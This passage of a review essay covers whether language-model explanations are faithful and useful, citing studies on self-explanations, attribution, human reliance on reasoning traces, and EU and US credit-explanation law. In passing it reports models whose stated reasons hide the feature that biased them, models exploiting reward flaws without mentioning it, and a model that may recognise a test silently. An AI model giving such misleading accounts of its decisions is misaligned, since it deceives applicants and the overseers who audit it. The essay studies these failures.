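4. Run CERTA, LEMON or MINUN, but let it change only the features on the list.

If a pair of records has eight fields, a method could change 255 combinations of them, but only 15 if it is limited to the four fields on the list. The version of Ellmer built on CERTA came within 0.01 of CERTA's faithfulness on average and matched its perfect score on flips. The hybrids cost as little as a tenth as much as the post-hoc methods.

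This is a sensible way to use a self-explanation, because the model only supplies guesses, which are then tested. But it reduces the number of tests by leaving most of the input untested. If all three self-explanations ranked the sentence about religion near the bottom, that sentence could drop off the list, and nobody would find out what happens without it. An auditor who suspects a hidden influence should therefore add it to the list by hand.

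### What models expect their features to do

In a workshop study on financial data, models did little better than chance at describing how input features affected their predictions. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, had four small open models predict bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of finance licences. They also asked each model whether each numerical feature would have a positive, neutral or negative impact, and compared the reply with the direction of the feature's Shapley values. The replies matched for 25–50% of features on average, or 29–57% when the model also had to give a reason, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three options.

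AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models responded to feature names, treating any feature with "profit" in its name as positive. They suggest replacing the names with neutral labels.

This poor result came from a test that was hard to pass. As in the same group's study of loan records, the models had to answer about each feature in general, rather than about its role in a particular decision. The question was also ambiguous, because a "positive" impact on a classification task could mean that the feature is useful for it. And the models were weak predictors, with average scores of 0.53 to 0.64 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, so there may have been little consistent behaviour to describe. The study is a good reason not to treat a model's general statements about lending as an account of its lending decisions, but it is weaker evidence about explanations of particular decisions.

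### The evidence in favour of self-explanations

Mayne and colleagues tested explanations of particular decisions, and their results are the strongest evidence that self-explanations help predict a model's answers. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, yes-or-no questions about health, income, employment and moral dilemmas. They formed 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly from real data, that differed in at most two features, and used five language models as predictors. The explanations improved prediction for all 18 models, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%. Using the models' reasoning traces instead of the explanations written for users led to the same conclusion.

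To check whether any competent paragraph about heart disease would have helped as much, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell most for the GPT-5 family, from 35.9% to 31.7%. The models' own explanations therefore contain something extra, but most of the benefit comes from information that another model could have supplied.

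The gains also varied by subject, averaging 43% for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had a car continue straight ahead and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it had the car swerve. All five predictors got this wrong after reading the explanation. This case should worry a lender, because the stated principle sounds neutral but the decision changed with the sex of the people involved.

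### Comparing kinds of explanation

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested both people and language models as predictors. They used pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car and whether it could outrun a sports car. Explanations raised a weaker model's prediction accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. Among 28 people, accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. We therefore can't assume that results from model predictors also hold for people.

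A second study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), put self-explanations and attribution through the same test. Three open models answered questions about encyclopedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with or without an explanation of the first answer. To make the attribution scores comparable with prose explanations, the researchers inserted the top-ranked sentence or word into a fixed template.

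| Explanation given to the predictor | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Rationale written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Top-ranked evidence, reworded by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Attribution predicted the effects of input changes well when it picked out a sentence, but was useless when it picked out a word. It also predicted them better than the rationales the model wrote afterwards, even though the rationales were more fluent. This suggests that a model's words don't always explain more than an attribution score.

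The reasoning written before the answer improved predictions the most, but much of the improvement had little to do with the particular model. Llama's reasoning improved predictions about Llama by 24.0 points and predictions about the other two models by 18.2 on average. In one case, the reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. The follow-up question asked when the Eastern one was founded, and the target model declined to answer. The predictor could foresee this by learning what was in the passage, without learning anything about how the model worked.

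The order in the table may not hold for other tasks either. In the study with yes-or-no questions, reasoning written before the answer was no better than a rationale written afterwards.

### Ordinary requests

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that finds odd behaviour in models' replies to real user requests and investigates it by editing the prompt. One user wanted an explanation of code containing the function randomNum(max, min). Gemma-3-27B's explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, although the code returns values from 2 to 11. The range was wrong in 26 of 30 replies. After CHIVE renamed the parameters a and b, it was wrong in one of 30. The original names had apparently caused the error.

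Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. Claude Opus 4.8 received the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. It ranked an edit that changed the behaviour above one that didn't 81.4% of the time without tools, and between 80.8% and 81.2% of the time with each tool. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor, two of the tools made the predictions clearly worse.

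The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. For the tool that describes internal activity in ordinary sentences, only 3 of 479 cases included an explicit statement that the part of the prompt caused the behaviour. This isn't evidence against methods that intervene in the network, such as the swap that turned "Austin" into "Sacramento". Karvonen and colleagues excluded these methods because an intervention comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to guess.

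They also asked models to predict themselves. In tests with planted hints, the question was whether removing the hint would change the answer. Before training, Qwen3-8B nearly always replied yes, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B nearly always replied no, so neither reply told the researchers much. Training on tens of thousands of CHIVE's experiments improved both models considerably, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of prompt. (Training on hints alone may not transfer so well. Karvonen and colleagues report that the method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) gained 35 points on hints but only two on general benchmark questions.)

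But Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of the privileged self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues report, because a different model trained on the same experiments predicted the first model's behaviour just as well. The two studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't directly contradict each other. When models were trained to write open-ended explanations of themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they named specific changes with confidence and were often wrong.

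The type of task probably explains part of the difference. A question about heart disease has a short list of features, any of which is natural to mention. In an ordinary request, the cause can be the name of a parameter, which neither the model nor its reader would normally mention.

### When one model's reasoning leads others to the same answer

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, changed the reasoning and kept the question the same. They took one model's chain of thought, removed any statement of the answer, gave it to other models as if it were their own, and measured how often the models agreed. On medical calculations, agreement among five models rose from 25% to as much as 66%. When the task was to find the instruction behind a set of examples, agreement rose from 54% to 62%.

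The models also agreed on wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B got 43% of the medical calculations right with its own reasoning, but only 24% with the reasoning of a much smaller model. In another experiment, further training made a small model's reasoning more persuasive to the others. Their agreement rose from 11% to 39%, but their average accuracy stayed at about 30%.

Generalisation of this kind differs from faithfulness because it concerns what readers conclude from a text, not how the first model reached its answer. A paragraph that calls an applicant's debts insurmountable might lead every model to refuse the loan, even if the first model wrote it because of the sentence about religion. Conversely, a chain of thought in a private code could be useless to other models even if it was essential to the one that wrote it. The difference is clearer still in an experiment by Pal and colleagues, who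 had several models write a chain together, with another model choosing each sentence from the candidates. These chains produced the most agreement, although no single model had reasoned that way.

Generalisation may be the more useful property for a scientist who wants to learn from a model's solution, but it doesn't help an applicant who wants to know why this model refused this loan.

### Longer outputs

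Most of these tasks end in a yes, a no, a number or a few words from a passage, so it is easy to see whether changing the input changed the answer. In longer texts, changes of meaning are again hard to separate from changes of wording. Huang and Chan included two datasets of longer text, but they measured shifts in the next-token probabilities at every fifth token, which can reflect either kind of change. Karvonen and colleagues reduce each reply to a yes or a no by checking whether it contains one specified behaviour. Mayne and colleagues call the extension to free text an open problem. None of these studies tests an explanation of a long series of actions by an agent, where one altered line in the instructions could change everything that follows.

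Researchers can also score an explanation only for changes they can make and test by running the model again, and those tests show what the change does without the explanation. An explanation is most useful for changes that nobody has tried, or for questions that no edit to the prompt can settle. Karvonen and colleagues mention one such question, which is whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test without writing that it had. For such questions, an explanation's success on the cases researchers can check is indirect evidence, and its value depends on how similar the two sets of cases are.

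## Whether explanations help people and satisfy the law

When Hong and Roth gave explanations to 28 people, they became much more confident about predicting a model's answers but hardly any better at it. Larger experiments have since tested whether explanations help people follow a model's reasoning, notice mistakes in it, or decide when to take its advice. The participants mostly judged answers to puzzles and factual questions. Someone refused a loan, by contrast, needs an explanation to understand the decision and perhaps contest it. European and American law give such people certain rights to an explanation.

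### Following a chain of thought

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether 80 people with university degrees could tell which sentences in a chain of thought affected later ones. The chains were written by DeepSeek's R1 and Qwen-3 for 15 simple maths problems. To find which sentences had an effect, the researchers deleted one at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence, the target. Each of the 50 test questions offered four earlier sentences, only one of which changed the target's meaning when deleted. Participants chose the right one 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody got half of the questions right. On 25 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, but it was right only 40% of the time.

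In one question, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that made the difference was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although the obvious choice is the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres.

The test doesn't show that people misjudge which steps the answer depended on, although the language models that Du and colleagues used as readers were poor at judging this. The problem already gives the distance, so the model doesn't need the restatement. Deleting the remark about going step by step changed what the model wrote next, but probably not its final answer. Participants did much better on R1's chains (38%) than on Qwen-3's (21%), so some models' reasoning may be easier to follow than others'.

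People can find a mistake in a model's written reasoning without knowing how the model used that text. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people look for planted errors in GPT-5's reasoning, presented in six formats. In plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located 95.5% of the errors and wrongly reported errors in 7.7% of the correct texts. When the model first wrote a plan and then carried it out, they located only 57.1% of the errors and wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of the correct texts. Yet slightly more participants named the planned format as their favourite than the plain one. Each rate comes from fewer than 50 judgements, so the exact figures may be unreliable, but the results are a good reason not to choose a format by asking users which one they like.

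Readers are worse at noticing omissions in an argument than contradictions or invented details. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read a model's moral judgement about a picture and a short description, along with its reasoning, which sometimes contained a planted error. Participants reported an error in 69% of the texts with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but only 39% of those with an omission. They also reported one in 15.5% of the texts that had none. A confident tone cut the odds of reporting an error by roughly 40%, while people's agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system stayed about the same.

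Loan applicants would probably notice an omission like the one in Claude's paragraph even less often than the participants in this experiment did. In the experiment, the text left out a premise or step that the argument needed, and participants could compare the text with the picture. Claude's paragraph left out the influence of religion, but its argument from a high debt-to-income ratio to a refusal is complete without it.

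### Good advice and bad advice

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers varied what came with the answer:

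| What came with Theta's answer | Participants' accuracy when Theta was right | Participants' accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made participants follow Theta's answers more often, whether the answers were right or wrong. Links to sources made participants more accurate in both cases, although 189 of the 308 never opened one. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of the links a model provides.

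Whether sources alone or explanations alone work better depends on how often the model is right. If people behaved as in the table whatever the model's accuracy, sources alone would produce more correct answers until the model was right about 75% of the time. Above that, explanations alone would do better, because they persuade people to follow a model that is usually right. People shown only explanations would still be more likely to accept the model's rare errors.

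Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, put the share at about half. Participants agreed with 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. The researchers hadn't planted these contradictions, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. But Park and colleagues did plant contradictions, and readers often caught them. If newer models produce fewer contradictions, their remaining errors may be harder to spot.

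Another approach is to argue against the answer as well as for it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people to judge R1's answers to science and maths problems from a very difficult entrance exam, half of which R1 had answered wrongly. With no explanation, participants accepted 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. An argument for the answer raised these rates to 74% and 58%. With arguments on both sides, the rates were 68% and 47%, both better than with no explanation. But only 25 people saw each version, and each judged only four wrong answers, so the fall from 54% to 47% amounts to about seven judgements.

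Palod and colleagues also conclude that reasoning traces make people accept answers, whether right or wrong. Their figures don't support this for R1's full chain of thought, which raised acceptance of right answers to 75% and left acceptance of wrong ones at 54%. Participants nevertheless rated the full chain of thought least helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They gave the highest rating to the one-sided argument, which a different model had written afterwards. That argument could give reasons why the answer might be right, but it did not record how R1 had found it.

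Whether an explanation helps also depends on the task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 27 people solved visual puzzles in three stages. Their accuracy was 37% on their own and 50% after they saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap, raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 49%. Explanations did help on logic questions from the American law-school admission test. People who saw ChatGPT-5's answer with its explanation got 72.5% of the questions right and corrected 47.5% of the model's errors. Those who saw only the answer got 48.5% right and corrected 27.5% of the errors.

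One likely reason is that readers can check a verbal argument against the question's wording, whereas checking a description of a visual pattern takes nearly as much work as solving the puzzle. That can't be the whole reason, because expert-written explanations raised accuracy on the logic questions only to 55.5%. Cohen and colleagues had 20 people per condition, so they can't say much about what made the model's explanations better.

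In an earlier experiment by Pafla and co-authors, *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), 136 people judged an AI's answers to questions about short passages. Some saw words highlighted by an attribution method or by other people, some read explanations written by people or by ChatGPT, and some saw no explanation. None of the explanations significantly improved participants' accuracy. Participants accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones, and they found the attribution method's highlights less helpful than the human ones. But they could look up the answer in the passage, so any explanation could add little. The study is better evidence that people dislike scattered highlights than that attribution can't help someone who is unable to check the answer.

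A loan officer could reasonably ask for sources and for the case against the model's recommendation. These would help the officer catch a misread income or a bad inference about debt. They would be less useful for detecting discrimination, because a discriminatory refusal can seem justified by the applicant's finances. The experiments tested whether people noticed wrong answers, not whether they noticed discrimination.

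### A phone contract for €10 a month

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the judgment in her case, published on BAILII, the information she received even showed that she had very good credit, contradicting the assessment.

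A court in Vienna asked the EU's Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her. The Viennese court's expert had recommended that the agency disclose the formula, her data and the value it had given her for each factor. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that information.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, sets out a different standard. The agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person assessed can understand which of her data it used and how. One suitable way may be to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Simply handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because that is neither a concise nor an intelligible explanation. If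 the agency says an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much she may see.

The case didn't involve a language model, but the standard fits one well. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation that misdescribes the decision. Following the suggestion about changed data means giving a causal explanation, which a lender can produce by editing the file and running the model again. A printout of billions of weights would fail for the same reason as the algorithm.

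The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender can't safely avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the model recommends, because the Court interpreted automated decisions broadly in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Lenders that build their own models don't rely on another company's score, but the same reasoning could well apply to them.

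### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right that also covers decisions people make with a system's help. Under Article 86, someone can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Euronews (2025) names assessing loan applications as a high-risk use.

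The right's start date is less clear. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postpones sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside those sections, and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026.

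On a literal reading, the right may already apply. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. A lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027, so the right can't apply yet. Applicants who want an explanation before then have a stronger claim under the GDPR, provided the decision was automated enough.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

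American law requires less detail. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons, and Regulation B, which implements it, requires the principal ones. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, but the lender can list a factor such as "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant.

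A short list of factors is much closer to an attribution score than to a chain of thought. It doesn't have to describe the model's inference, so a method that can't express an inference could still be adequate for producing it. The difficulty is choosing the factors, because those with nearly equal scores can change order from one estimate to the next.

A language model can also produce a list in the right form without meeting the standard. In the mortgage audit by Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, the models chose standard reason codes after they denied the application. A lender could copy those codes into a notice but would have no evidence that they described what led to the denial. Even a correct notice would not make every refusal lawful, because the same Act prohibits religious discrimination. If a lender found that the sentence about religion was a principal reason, it would have to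 change the decision, not just report the reason.

### The claim that no current method is good enough

Guo, Wu and Yiu, in *Position: Current XAI Methods Cannot Satisfy Financial AI Explainability Requirements*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argue that lenders can't meet these duties with language models at all. They examine six sets of requirements, including the AI Act and those of American, British, Singaporean and Hong Kong authorities. Their case against the methods has three parts:

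- Exact Shapley values take exponentially more computation as the number of tokens grows.
- LIME, which fits a simple formula around one decision, can rank the same input differently on repeated runs.
- Chains of thought leave out what matters. In experiments they cite, only one of 426 biased outputs acknowledged the feature that had biased it, and models that had learned to exploit flaws in their reward mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

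Guo and colleagues conclude that either interpretability has to improve fundamentally or regulators should restrict what financial firms may use language models for. They call the present situation "regulatory compliance theater".

The first two points are weaker than they look, because lenders can use approximate scores and report ties. The third is stronger, but the figure of one in 426 probably comes from the 2023 experiments by Turpin and colleagues. Newer reasoning models mention hints far more often, though still not reliably enough for a legal notice based only on the model's own explanation.

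The paper considers six counterarguments, including ones about hybrid architectures and outcome-based regulation. In a hybrid, a language model might only fill in a form, leaving the decision to a fixed scoring rule. The lender could then state exactly how each entry affected the decision, but would still have to check the entries.

Under outcome-based regulation, regulators would judge a lender by its results, such as its approval rates for different groups. That can expose discrimination, but the Austrian customer still wouldn't have learned why she was refused a phone contract.

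Another reply is that the paper's title concerns whether explanation methods satisfy the law, but a lender can also run tests. The Court of Justice suggested telling people what would have changed the result, and a lender can find that out by testing, without Shapley values, LIME or the model's own account. The paper's conclusion is therefore convincing if regulators require a complete and faithful description of how a language model works, but much less so if they require a correct account of which factors affected a particular decision.

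### The model or the decision

The European and American duties described here mostly concern the decision. The GDPR requires the company to explain how it used the person's data, Article 86 requires the main elements of the decision, and Regulation B requires its principal reasons. Buijsman likewise argues that people need to be able to explain decisions, not necessarily models. Article 86 also covers the AI system, but only its role in the procedure. A lender can use its own records to describe that role, including whether staff saw the recommendation before they read the file and how often they overrode it.

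A lender can't explain a decision truthfully without evidence about whatever made it. If a loan officer read the file independently and refused the loan because of the applicant's debt, the officer can give that reason. If the officer simply followed Claude, the refusal depended on the facts that affected Claude's output, and the officer's own view of the debt may have had nothing to do with it. The lender then needs some evidence about the model, but far less than a complete description of it.

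Attribution graphs come closest to explaining the model, but they are incomplete, take hours to read and require access to the model's internal activity. A supervisory authority investigating a lender might find one useful. To explain the decision, a lender can use attribution or the model's stated reasoning to choose which facts to test, then change those facts and run the model again. This also works for closed models, as long as the version that made the decision is still available.

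Suppose the model refuses an applicant's file in 92 of 100 runs, but in only 35 of 100 when the lender lowers the debts listed in the file by a fifth. The lender can truthfully tell the applicant that debt was a principal reason and that owing a fifth less would probably have changed the result. If the model refuses another applicant's file in only 55 of 100 runs, the lender should, to be truthful, tell that applicant that the same file might have been approved on another run. None of the laws was written with that explanation in mind, but it would help an applicant challenge the decision.

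A small influence is harder to establish for one person. If removing the sentence about religion lowered refusals of the first file from 92 to 90 in 100, the difference could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 3.7 percentage points, the average in the Claude test, the lender would need about 1,000 runs of each version. It could pay for that many in a disputed case but not for every refusal. A lender that wants to rule out discrimination should therefore test many paired files before it uses the model, because a hundred runs of a single file may be too few to answer an applicant who asks later.
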